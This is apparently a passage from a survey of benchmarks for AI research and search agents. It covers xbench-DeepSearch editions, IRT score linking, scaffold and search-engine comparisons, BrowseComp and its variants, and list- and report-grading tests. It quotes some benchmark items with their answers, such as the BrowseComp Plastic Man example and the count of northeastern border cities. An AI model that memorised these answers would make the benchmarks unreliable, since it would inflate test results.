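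Gemini 3 Pro was also fairly consistent. All five drafts were right on 68 questions, all five were wrong on 6, and the results were mixed on the other 26. About 84% of the individual drafts were right, and choosing among them raised the score to 90%, a gain that a user who ran the model once would not get.

### Counting border cities

*ReThinker* lists border geography in northeast China as one topic. A question on it might ask how many cities in the three northeastern provinces border a foreign country. A single search might be enough if a page gives the total. Otherwise, the agent has to count the cities using a map or a list of districts.

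The agent first has to identify the provinces. In Chinese, "the three northeastern provinces" is a fixed phrase for Heilongjiang, Jilin and Liaoning. Inner Mongolia also borders Russia and lies partly in the northeast, so an agent that reads the phrase loosely would wrongly include places there.

It then has to go through each province's large administrative divisions and check whether any part of each one touches Russia or North Korea. The location of the main town is not enough. Tonghua in Jilin, for example, reaches the North Korean border only through Ji'an, a smaller city that it administers. The full list is:

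- **Heilongjiang (8):** Daxing'anling, Heihe, Yichun, Hegang, Jiamusi, Shuangyashan, Jixi and Mudanjiang
- **Jilin (3):** Yanbian, Baishan and Tonghua
- **Liaoning (1):** Dandong

The total is 12, but Daxing'anling and Yanbian are officially prefectures, not cities, so a strict reader would answer 10. Someone who also counted smaller cities such as Ji'an would get a higher number. A careful question writer would specify which kind of unit counts, and a second person answering independently would probably notice if the wording left this unclear.

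Each place on the list is easy to look up, but it is hard to find them all. The same skill matters in a research report that claims to cover every competitor in a market. However, an answer with one place missing gets no credit, while a report with one competitor missing might still be useful.

### Keeping the answers secret and marking them

xbench publishes the questions and answers on its code page in encrypted files to keep search engines from indexing them, and asks users not to post the plain text. The page also provides the decryption program. Encryption therefore makes an agent less likely to come across an answer while searching, but it does not stop a developer from training on the questions. Anyone can decrypt the answers to both public DeepSearch sets, whereas GAIA keeps its test set answers private.

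An LLM judge, by default Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, grades the answers. GAIA's exact-match program would reject "12 cities" if the stored answer were "12," but a judge can accept it, along with the number written in Chinese characters. This flexibility matters for Chinese-language questions because a foreign name can have several Chinese spellings. However, the judge can make mistakes, and scores may also vary because other teams can use a different judge. The *xbench-DeepSearch* guide from MiroMind, a company that builds research agents, uses an OpenAI model.

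The same guide describes a way to raise the score by running the agent several times. Another model, OpenAI's o3 by default, then reads the final summaries of all the runs and chooses an answer, considering which answers are equivalent and how reliable their sources are. As with GAIA's consensus scores, this method is legitimate but more expensive than a single run.

### The two published rankings

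HSG labels each edition by year and month, so 2505 is the May 2025 edition and 2510 is the October 2025 edition. In the first ranking, OpenAI's o3 with search led with "65+", followed by the smaller o4-mini-high with "60+". ByteDance's Doubao assistant in Deep Think mode, xAI's Grok-3 DeeperSearch and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in Deep Research mode shared third place with "50+". So o3 with ordinary search beat two products made for long research. The ranking does not include ChatGPT's own deep research mode.

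The scores are bands, apparently five points wide, and not exact percentages. The second ranking also has estimates of the cost and time per task:

| Product | Company | Accuracy | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-Pro | OpenAI | 75+ | $0.085 | 5–8 |
| SuperGrok Expert | xAI | 40+ | $0.08 | 3–5 |
| Fellou | Fellou | 35+ | $2 | 5–8 |
| Minimax Agent | Minimax | 35+ | $1.10 | 8–15 |
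| StepFun Research | StepFun | 35+ | Free | 8–15 |
| Flowith | Flowith | 35+ | $0.10 | 8–15 |
| Skywork | Kunlun | 35+ | $0.55 | 3–5 |
| Manus Agent | Manus | 35+ | $0.63 | 3–5 |
| Doubao Deep Research | ByteDance | 35+ | Free | 5–8 |
| Genspark Super Agent | MainFunc | 30+ | $0.15 | 3–5 |
| Coze Space | ByteDance | 30+ | Free | 2–3 |

ChatGPT-5-Pro's lead of about 35 points is far too large to be due to chance. The order of the other ten means little, because a score near 35% on 100 questions has a sampling margin of about plus or minus 9 points. OpenAI's lead is notable because the test uses the Chinese web, where one might expect companies such as ByteDance to have an advantage.

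Spending more money or time did not reliably produce better answers. Fellou cost more than $5 per correct answer, while ChatGPT-5-Pro cost about 11 cents. StepFun's agent took up to three times as long as Skywork's but scored in the same band.

The cost figures are hard to interpret because HSG does not explain on the code page how it calculated them. If it got the $0.085 by dividing the $200 monthly price of OpenAI's Pro plan by a number of tasks, that number was about 2,350 a month, or 78 a day. A subscriber who ran ten tasks a month would pay $20 per task.

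HSG tested these products in August 2025, two months before it published the questions, so none of them could have found the published files during the test or learned them in training. Outside teams that ran the same questions after October did not have this protection.

The second edition was probably harder than the first. xAI's entry fell from 50+ to 40+ and ByteDance's Doubao from 50+ to 35+, although both companies had updated their products in the meantime. The tested versions also differed in mode, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

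### Which edition a score comes from

HSG promised to publish results every month and new questions every quarter. A quarterly schedule would have produced about four new editions by June 2026, but xbench's dataset page listed only one, dated October 24, 2025. The project's newest public dataset at the time was a different test, AgentIF-OneDay, from January 2026. The code page shows one round of DeepSearch results for each edition. HSG may have renewed its confidential questions more often, but outside researchers had two public DeepSearch sets.

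They also kept using the older edition. It had about 1,590 recent downloads on the dataset page, compared with 1,020 for the 2510 edition. Wizwand's *deep search*, a page on a site that collects scores from research papers, lists a 2026 score of 82 on "DS-2505." It also has separate entries called "xbench DeepSearch (test)," "XBench DeepSearch" and "xbench-DS," none of which gives an edition.

The edition matters a great deal when comparing scores. Two other Wizwand pages list scores for some of the same models. Wizwand's *Deep Information Retrieval and Research on xbench DeepSearch* has averages over eight runs from November 2025, with no edition label. These scores probably come from the first edition, because o3's score of 67 is within the range HSG gave it in May 2025. Wizwand's *Agentic Web Interaction on xbench DeepSearch 2510 (test)* has single-attempt scores from April 2026.

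| Model | Unlabeled, probably 2505 | 2510 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.8 | 66 | −11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71 | 51 | −20 |
| GLM-4.6 | 70 | 47 | −23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71 | 44 | −27 |

Differences in tools and settings may explain some of the gap, but all four models lost more than ten points. A reader who thought both columns came from the same test would conclude that the models had become much worse in five months.

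Papers often don't make clear which edition of xbench-DeepSearch they used. *ReThinker* reports a score of 75.0 for Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch. *TreeSeeker* (2026), a paper on a search method that can abandon a failed line of inquiry and return to an earlier one, reports 45.0 for a Tongyi model of the same size. Its table calls the benchmark only "XBench-DS," a short name that Yu and colleagues also use. The 30-point gap is about what a change of edition would produce, though different search tools could also account for part of it.

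MiroMind's MiroThinker-v1.0-72B scored 77.8 in the unlabeled list. The later *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) reports only 72.0 for H1, against 75.0 for GPT-5, even though H1 is the stronger MiroMind system and scored 88.5 on GAIA to v1.0-72B's 81.9. H1 was therefore most likely tested on the harder 2510 edition.

Even two scores from the same edition may not be comparable. *Bathys* (2026), a paper on deep search agents, warns that search tools, tool budgets, stopping rules and the choice of judge can all greatly change the same model's score, so comparisons are meaningful only when these are fixed.

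The first edition was becoming saturated, much as HSG's private sets had. Its best score rose from the 65+ band in May 2025 to 90% in *ReThinker* nine months later, assuming *ReThinker* used that edition. Quarterly renewal would have dealt with this but made scores harder to compare over time, which was the second of the problems that had led HSG to pause in 2025.

### Comparing scores when the questions change

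Chen and colleagues propose solving that problem with *item response theory* (IRT), a statistical method that makers of school and entrance exams use to compare people who took different versions of a test. A raw score depends on both the test taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions, and IRT estimates the two separately.

The model gives each agent an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The probability that the agent answers the question correctly is

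*p*(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

An agent whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If *a* = 1, an agent of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. If a new edition raised the typical difficulty from 0 to 2, this agent's score would fall from about 73% to 27% even though its ability had not changed.

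Discrimination controls how sharply a question separates weaker agents from stronger ones. For a question of difficulty 0, the formula gives these chances of a right answer:

| Ability θ | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |

A higher *a* makes the curve steeper. The slope is *a* × *p* × (1 − *p*), which equals *a*/4 at θ = *b*, where *p* is one half. A high-*a* question therefore separates agents very well near its own difficulty and poorly elsewhere, while a low-*a* question separates them weakly over a wide range. Chen and colleagues write the opposite, that questions with a higher *a* have a "gentler slope" and so separate agents over a wider range of ability, and HSG repeats this.

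The formula is the standard one, so the mistake may not have affected any calculations. But someone who followed the description when choosing questions for a new edition might mistake low-*a* questions, which strong and weak agents answer almost equally well, for the most informative ones and keep them.

A program estimates the values from a table with a row for each agent and a column for each question. Each cell marks the agent's answer as right or wrong, or is blank if the agent was never tested on that question. The program looks for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed answers most probable. The method allows blanks, which is useful because companies withdraw old versions of their agents and nobody can then test those versions on new questions.

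However, if two editions have no agents or questions in common, the data cannot show whether the second edition was harder or its agents were weaker. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty in one edition would leave θ − *b*, and so every probability in the model, unchanged.

The four models in the table of Wizwand scores can be used to roughly link the two editions. If *a* = 1 and all questions within an edition are equally hard, a score *s* implies θ − *b* = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)). For DeepSeek-V3.2, θ − *b* is 0.90 at 71% and 0.04 at 51%, so the second edition was harder by 0.86. The same calculation gives 0.59 for GPT-5, 0.97 for GLM-4.6 and 1.14 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The average across all four models is 0.89.

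The adjustment widens the gap between HSG's two winners from 10 points to an estimated 23. In raw scores, ChatGPT-5-Pro got 75% on the second edition and o3 got 65% on the first. A score of 75% corresponds to θ − *b* = 1.10, and adding 0.89 gives 1.99, which is equivalent to about 88% on the first edition. Using the smallest and largest of the four shifts instead would put ChatGPT-5-Pro between 84% and 90%.

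This calculation is crude because the two sets of scores came from different runs and tools. Contamination could also distort it. If the four models had seen answers from the first edition in training, their scores on it would be too high, which would make the second edition look harder than it was. The adjusted scores of all agents that took the second edition would then also be too high.

Chen and colleagues tried the full method on results from OpenCompass, a public leaderboard of language models that has changed its questions every one to three months since February 2024. The raw scores rank the models within each round but are not comparable between rounds. The estimated abilities show steady growth, with a fast rise for Google's Gemini models after October 2024 and two jumps for DeepSeek, with V2 and R1. These patterns are plausible, but Chen and colleagues did not check them against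 an independent measure of ability. The trial also did not cover products whose answers depend on a changing web. For those products, a question becomes harder when a page it depends on disappears, but the IRT model gives each question a single fixed difficulty.

No product version appears in both published DeepSearch rankings, so the rankings alone cannot link the two editions. Eleven products are also far too few for the method to estimate a separate difficulty and discrimination for each of 100 questions, since each question would have only eleven right-or-wrong marks. HSG would have to run a larger group of models on both sets, which is possible for models that developers can still download or call through an API. The firm said it would report IRT scores for agent products, but the DeepSearch rankings on its code page give only accuracy bands.

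## Controlled comparisons of models, scaffolds and search engines

The GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch rankings compare complete systems, each combining a language model, a scaffold and a search engine, so a difference in scores could come from any of these parts. Several groups have therefore run experiments that change one part and keep the others as constant as possible.

### The same models in two scaffolds

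Researchers at Princeton built software that runs agents on standard benchmarks under the same conditions and records every model call and its cost. Their paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, covers 21,730 task attempts on nine benchmarks, including GAIA. The attempts cost about $40,000 in total.

Princeton lists 23 complete runs on GAIA's validation set. They cover ten models, four of them at two reasoning settings, for a total of 14 configurations. The reasoning setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts. For Claude models, "high" allows up to 4,096 reasoning tokens.

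The runs used two scaffolds. The HAL Generalist Agent has general-purpose tools and the same prompts for every benchmark, while Open Deep Research is built for web research. The two most accurate runs both used the generalist scaffold with high reasoning. Claude Opus 4 answered 107 questions correctly (64.8%) at a cost of $666, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 106 (64.2%) for $122.

For four configurations, the leaderboard allows a direct comparison of the two scaffolds:

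| Model and reasoning setting | Generalist scaffold | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 64.2%, $122 | 35.8%, $114 |
| o4-mini, low | 58.2%, $73 | 47.9%, $81 |
| o4-mini, high | 54.5%, $59 | 55.8%, $185 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.4%, $5 | 28.5%, $13 |

Changing the scaffold lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy by 28 points, more than the gap between it and DeepSeek V3 when both used the generalist scaffold. For o4-mini at high reasoning, the change barely affected accuracy but tripled the cost. Nine of the 14 configurations have two runs, and the difference in accuracy between the two ranged from less than 1 point to 28, with a median of 10. In five of the nine, the more accurate run was also cheaper.

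The effect of reasoning also depended on the scaffold. More reasoning lowered o4-mini's score by 4 points in the generalist scaffold and raised it by 8 in Open Deep Research. Across all the benchmarks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that higher reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. A difference between two scores may therefore come from the reasoning setting rather than the scaffold. Claude Opus 4, for example, appears at 64.8% with high reasoning and at 57.6% and 30.3% without it.

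The Princeton team had found that scaffolds built for the task usually beat the generalist one on two other benchmarks, one for coding and one for reproducing scientific papers. But on GAIA the generalist scaffold won three of the four comparisons above, so a scaffold built for research is not necessarily better for research questions.

A poor match between model and scaffold can also make a model score below its ability. Claude Opus 4.1, which is newer than Opus 4, scored 28.5% on GAIA for $1,307, while Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 32.7% for $8. Opus 4.1 is unlikely to have been the weaker model. The team's paper warns that scaffolds can fail silently, so that a software fault looks like a wrong answer from the model.

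Each configuration in these comparisons ran only once in each scaffold, so gaps of a few points could be chance. Each scaffold has its own tools, so changing the scaffold may also change how the agent searches. The team also had trouble keeping the models fixed because some providers replaced a model without notice and kept the same name. None of the ten models is newer than August 2025.

The scaffold still matters with newer models. EconoTimes (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the organizers' standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter for the developer's own interface.

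### Repeated runs, confidence and reworded questions

The leaderboard's single runs can't show whether a system would get the same result tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore held the scaffold fixed and ran 15 models on GAIA's validation set five times each. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026. For each question, the researchers took the share *p* of the five runs that were right and calculated

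outcome consistency = average over all questions of (2*p* − 1)²

A question counts as 1 if the agent gets it right every time or wrong every time, 0.36 if the agent gets it right in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

On Princeton's online GAIA results page, titled *Benchmark*, the most accurate agent has 79.2% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.84. That consistency means that between 28 and 41 of the 165 questions changed between right and wrong over five runs. The lower figure assumes that every unstable question split three-to-two, and the higher figure assumes four-to-one. The least accurate agent, at 12.9%, also had a consistency of 0.84, because failing a question every time counts as consistent, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

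Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent, after it had finished, how confident it was, and measured the calibration and discrimination of these confidence ratings. *Calibration* is good if, for example, the agent is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

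An agent that is right 79% of the time and reports 79% confidence on every question has perfect calibration but useless discrimination. The most accurate agent's discrimination was nearly useless, at 0.57. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA did not, and it got worse in some of the newest models. Discrimination matters more to someone reading a research answer, because it determines whether the stated confidence helps them decide which answers to check.

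For the third test, GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each question, and the researchers divided each agent's accuracy on the rewordings by its accuracy on the originals. The most accurate agent kept 88% of its score, which would bring it down to about 70%. Another agent scored 73.3% on the originals and kept 96% of that, which would also leave it at about 70%. The first agent's six-point lead on GAIA's exact wording would disappear with different phrasing. Part of the loss may come from flaws in the rewordings, since GAIA's questions depend on small details that a paraphrase can obscure.

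Technical faults did much less harm. When the researchers made tools fail with 20% probability, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 99% of their accuracy.

Over the 24 months the models span, accuracy rose far more than reliability, which barely improved on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues caution that they used a single scaffold for GAIA and that another might give different results.

### BrowseComp: questions built backward

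GAIA mixes searching with calculation, image reading and file handling, so its scores don't isolate search ability. OpenAI's BrowseComp, published in 2025, has 1,266 questions that test almost only search. Each has a short answer that is hard to find but easy to check. One of OpenAI's published examples asks for a fictional character who sometimes speaks to the audience, got help from ascetics in his backstory, is known for his humor, and had a television show that ran for fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and 1980s.

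The answer is Plastic Man. Someone who knows this can confirm each clue in a few minutes, but finding the answer means searching through thousands of characters, because no single clue narrows the field enough. Question writers create this imbalance by starting with the answer and working backward to the clues, as developers do for the training questions described earlier.

A writer who works backward from the answer knows that it fits every clue but cannot easily prove that no other answer does. An agent that finds a second character who fits would get no credit.

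According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the writers also checked that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's deep research could not solve the questions.

That difficulty has mostly gone. The table accompanying OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. With 1,266 questions, the sampling margin near 90% is about ±1.7 points, so the top three are too close to rank.

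Most of the developers' figures are for a single agent, but several companies have also tested the same model as a team of agents. The figures below come from Steel.dev, from R&D World (2026), which compiled Anthropic's results, and from Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*.

| Model | One agent | Several agents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9% | 78.4% | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 2.8 |
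| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 86.6% | 1.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% | 1.8 |

Every model gained, by 2 to 5 points. As with LongCat, part of the gain may come from extra computation.

Smaller changes to the scaffold can matter more. Steel.dev lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B at 78.6% with a scaffold that used a "discard-all" method to clear old material from the context window, and at 69.0% with one that used a simple method to condense it.

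Contamination also affects these scores. When Anthropic improved its check for answers that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached by unintended routes, it found 3 more in the single-agent run and marked them wrong. It found 11 in the multi-agent run, blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions. The model still answered 8 of them correctly. Both scores fell by about a quarter of a point.

### Changing only the search engine

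OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many AI models through one interface, ran BrowseComp on the live web with four models and several commercial search engines. OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* (2026) gives the results for a limit of 25 search turns:

| Model | Perplexity | Parallel | Exa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 86.3% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.0% | 69.1% | 67.4% |
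| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.0% | 56.0% | 68.4% |

For each model, scores with the best and worst search engines were between 5 and 18 points apart. A good engine could partly make up for a weaker model. DeepSeek V4 Flash with Perplexity scored 77.0% at about 8 cents a question, while GPT-5.6 Sol with Exa scored 77.8% at 54 cents.

The search budget had an even larger effect. Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity scored 35.8% with one search turn, 66.5% with up to 5 and 89.0% with up to 25. The budget also changed which model scored higher. GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Opus 5 by 46.3% to 35.8% with one turn, but trailed it by 82.4% to 89.0% with up to 25.

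OpenRouter, which ran the test, earns money from such choices. The ten best configurations were tested on between 99 and 1,241 questions each, so some of the smaller gaps between their scores may be due to chance. The models read only excerpts from search results and could not open pages, which helps to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scored at least 8 points below OpenAI's own figure. The web also changes from day to day, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

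### BrowseComp-Plus: the same documents for everyone

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. Every agent searches the same collection, so a difference between two agents cannot come from changes to the web or from one company having a better search service.

To build the collection, the researchers needed the pages supporting each BrowseComp answer, but OpenAI had not published those pages. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it find a page for every clue. It failed on 124 of the 1,266 questions. For another 137, at least one page could not be downloaded. Fourteen university students then spent over 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions and searching for missing evidence, and accepted 830.

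The collection includes misleading pages because an agent would find the answers too easily among supporting pages alone. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and the researchers ran these through Google and added the results, which are on topic but usually lack the evidence. On average, each question has 6 supporting documents and 76 misleading ones.

The researchers then paired a range of models with different retrievers. BM25, a classic keyword method, ranks a document higher when it contains more of the query's words, and gives rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural retriever, converts the query and each document into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. It can match a query about a bridge's "designer" to a page that says "engineer."

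| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Searches | Accuracy with Qwen3 retriever | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 23.2 | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 25.9 | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 7.4 | 28.7% | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 11.2 | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 10.4 | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| Search-R1 (32B) | 3.9% | 1.8 | 10.4% | 1.7 |

Using the same keyword retriever and documents, GPT-5 scored 55.9% and Search-R1, an open model trained to search, scored 3.86%. The 52-point gap therefore comes from the models and how they used the search tool. GPT-5 searched more than 23 times per question, and Search-R1 searched fewer than twice.

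Replacing BM25 with the better Qwen3 retriever helped every model and reduced the number of searches. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 with BM25 but trailed both with Qwen3, so a ranking of models from one retriever may not hold for another.

The GPT-4.1 tests separate the effects of the components most clearly because they also varied how the model read documents. In the standard setup, a search returned five results, each cut to its first 512 tokens.

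| What GPT-4.1 worked with | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BM25 results, cut short | 14.6% |
| Qwen3 retriever results, cut short | 35.4% |
| The same, plus a tool for opening whole documents | 43.6% |
| All the supporting documents, with no searching | 93.5% |

The last figure means that GPT-4.1 could nearly always work out the answer once it had the evidence, so most of its failures came from not finding that evidence. The retriever may not be solely responsible, since the model writes the queries, and giving it the right documents also spares it from choosing among misleading ones. The open model Qwen3-32B scored 83.3% when it received the documents and 10.4% when it had to search with the better retriever, which again suggests that searching was its main weakness.

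The full-document tool, a change to the scaffold, added 8 points for GPT-4.1 but only 1 for Qwen3-32B, which seldom used it. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), the agent has no retriever and searches the BrowseComp-Plus files directly with terminal commands. This makes the model, scaffold and retriever hard to separate, much as in DR Tulu 2, which also reads its sources through a terminal.

It is less clear how the strongest models of late 2026 would score on BrowseComp-Plus than on the original BrowseComp. The conference version of the BrowseComp-Plus paper, by Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), still gives GPT-5's 70.1% as its headline result, although GPT-5 is more than a year old. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra includes BrowseComp but not BrowseComp-Plus. Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* ranks agents and retrievers separately. The small open agents in Ai2's tests of December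 2026 scored at most 53.6%.

### What a fixed collection leaves out

Chen and colleagues tested whether 100,195 documents were too few by adding a large general collection, bringing the total to 9,771,311. They call this roughly ten times the original size, but it is nearly 98 times. They conclude that the larger collection did not change the ranking of retrievers or agents.

The order stayed the same, but the gaps narrowed. The better retriever's advantage over BM25 fell from 6.9 points to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B and from 6.5 to 3.6 for Search-R1. The researchers ran this check only on those two models, the weakest in the study, so it is uncertain how much of GPT-5's 14-point gain would remain in a collection closer to the size of the web.

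*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) calls the original BrowseComp-Plus collection relatively small and introduces BrowseComp-Wikipedia, in which the agent searches Wikipedia instead. The version in *CORE* (2026) has 232 questions and 6,083,989 articles from a November 1, 2023 copy of Wikipedia. *CORE* also uses a version of BrowseComp-Plus with a web collection of 400 billion tokens that other researchers had assembled independently of the questions. This independence matters because nearly every page in the original collection is there because of some BrowseComp question, whereas most of the real web has nothing to do with what a user wants.

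The selection also favors questions whose evidence can be found. About a third of BrowseComp's questions dropped out, mostly because o3 or the students could not assemble the evidence or a page would not download. A real user most needs an agent to cope, or to admit that it has failed, in cases like these.

A stored collection also leaves out some difficulties of searching the live web. An agent looking for a commuter bike online has to notice that a review is a year old and that the price has risen since. In BrowseComp-Plus, the pages never change, the answer is always in the collection, and no site blocks the agent. The fixed collection keeps agents from finding copies of the answers while they search, but it does not help if a model saw them in training. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* notes that papers, leaderboards and logs increasingly expose BrowseComp's questions and answers.

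Rabanser and colleagues recommend that testers change the conditions on purpose instead of freezing everything, for example by rewording requests, renaming the fields that a tool returns or making a service fail. Testers would also repeat the same tasks over time. This would measure how an agent copes with change, and testers would keep a record of what changed. The test would still use questions with one stored answer each.

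## Tests that grade answer lists and whole reports

Each question in BrowseComp-Plus has a single answer, but much real research needs a complete list, such as all the competitors in a market or all the trials of a vaccine. A benchmark can grade an agent's list by comparing it with a stored one. Some requests, like the one for a commuter bike, have no stored answer. To grade a whole report, a benchmark has to rely on a language model's judgment, so the reliability of that judgment matters as much as the score.

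### DeepSearchQA: missing and surplus items

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), from a team mostly at Google, has 900 prompts in 17 fields, including finance, health and geography. One prompt asks for every country with a population of 1 to 2 million, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. An agent has to collect candidates, notice when two names refer to the same thing, and decide when to stop, since no page confirms that a list is complete. Some prompts have only one answer, which is usually obscure.

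Three reviewers researched each prompt without seeing the stored answer, and the team dropped prompts that turned out to be ambiguous. Most prompts specify a date or a fixed source so that the right answer stays the same.

An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides which submitted items match stored ones. Two figures follow from its decisions. *Precision* (*P*) is the share of submitted items that are right, and *recall* (*R*) is the share of stored items that the agent found. The main score, F1, combines them:

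F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

This equals twice the number of right items divided by the combined length of the two lists. If the stored list for the vaccination prompt had five countries, different answers would score as follows:

| Submitted answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Fully correct |
| Four of the five | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | Partially correct |
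| All five and two wrong ones | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 | Correct with extraneous answers |
| Four of the five and two wrong ones | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 | Partially correct |
| All five and 45 wrong ones | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | Correct with extraneous answers |

The last row shows why an agent gains nothing by listing every small country. F1 penalizes missing and surplus items almost equally, but a missing item may be worse for the reader. A reader can check and delete a surplus country in a minute, but has nothing to check when a country is missing.

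The table below gives results for six of the ten systems that Gupta and colleagues tested. The partially correct share is 100% minus the sum of the three shares they published.

| Percentage of prompts | Fully correct | Partially correct | All items, plus extras | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro, high reasoning | 65 | 13 | 8 | 14 | 79.0 |
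| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59 | 14 | 7 | 20 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 57 | 21 | 10 | 13 | 76.9 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44 | 24 | 12 | 20 | 66.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 | 21 | 4 | 51 | 40.2 |

The two leaders are too close to separate on fully correct answers, where the margin of error is about 3 points either way. The order also depends on the measure, since GPT-5 got more lists exactly right than Gemini 3 Pro but had a lower F1.

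Some failures had little to do with searching. For a question about airports' on-time rankings, GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that seemed to hold all the data, reported that it could not open the file, and stopped. Gemini Deep Research had the same problem but tried other sources and got part of the answer. On a question about freight in EU countries, Gemini found the right countries but estimated their tonnages and ranked the countries in the wrong order.

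Running the Gemini agent eight times per prompt raised the share of fully correct answers from 67% to 86%. If the 86% is a pass@8 score, which counts a prompt as correct when any of the eight runs is correct, it overstates what a user would get.

Google ran a comparison that its own agent won, with a Google model as the judge. Kaggle, which Google owns, carried out the final tests. The scaffold again made a large difference. In February 2026 Perplexity moved its Deep Research product to Claude Opus 4.5 and reported 79.5% on DeepSearchQA, according to WrittenlyHub's *Perplexity Claims Top Accuracy for Deep Research, Open-Sources New DRACO Benchmark*. The article does not name the measure, but the same model scored far lower on every measure in Google's test.

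### WANDR: checking the evidence for each record

DeepSearchQA compares answers with a stored list and ignores where the agent found them. Perplexity's WANDR, short for Wide ANd Deep Research, also grades the evidence. According to gmagazine, WANDR has 500 data-collection tasks that involve 170,495 records. Judging by its name, one task concerns former heads of research at drug companies.

According to the code page for Perplexity's *WANDR*, the agent saves its records to files in a required format. The grading software then fetches the pages the agent submitted as evidence, standardizes names, removes duplicates and has an OpenAI model judge the records. A plausible record with a dead link therefore cannot earn full credit.

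The software can test six agent services, sold by Perplexity, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Exa and Parallel. Perplexity's came first, with 0.363 on a "soft" version of F1, gmagazine reports. Perplexity also ranked first on DRACO, its own benchmark for long reports. The grader fetches pages through Perplexity's service, so a rival's record might lose credit if it relied on a page that the service could not read. The tasks and grading code are public, so a rival can rerun the comparison, though Perplexity warns that a full run "can be very expensive."

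The low winning score suggests that large, documented collections are much harder than short lists. *WideSearch* (2025), another test of broad searching, has agents gather many facts about many items and arrange them in a table. In OpenRouter's (2026) tests, GPT-5.6 Sol with Perplexity's search engine scored highest, at 84.0%. That score counts individual entries, and the tasks differ from WANDR's, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

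### DeepResearch Bench and its RACE score

The most widely used benchmark for whole reports is *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025). It started from 96,147 anonymized questions that people had put to a chatbot with web search. A language model picked out 44,019 that called for deep research and sorted them into 22 fields. Specialists, either PhD holders or senior practitioners with more than five years' experience, then wrote 100 new tasks in the same proportions across fields, half in Chinese and half in English. The mix of subjects therefore reflects real demand, but the tasks are harder and more precisely worded than most of what people type.

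The main score, RACE, rates a report on four dimensions: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. The calculation has four steps.

1. The judge model proposes a weight for each dimension *d* in light of the task. It does so *T* times, and the average becomes the final weight: *W*_d = (1/*T*) Σ *w*_d.
2. For each dimension, the judge writes a set of criteria specific to the task, with weights *w*_d,k that add up to 1.
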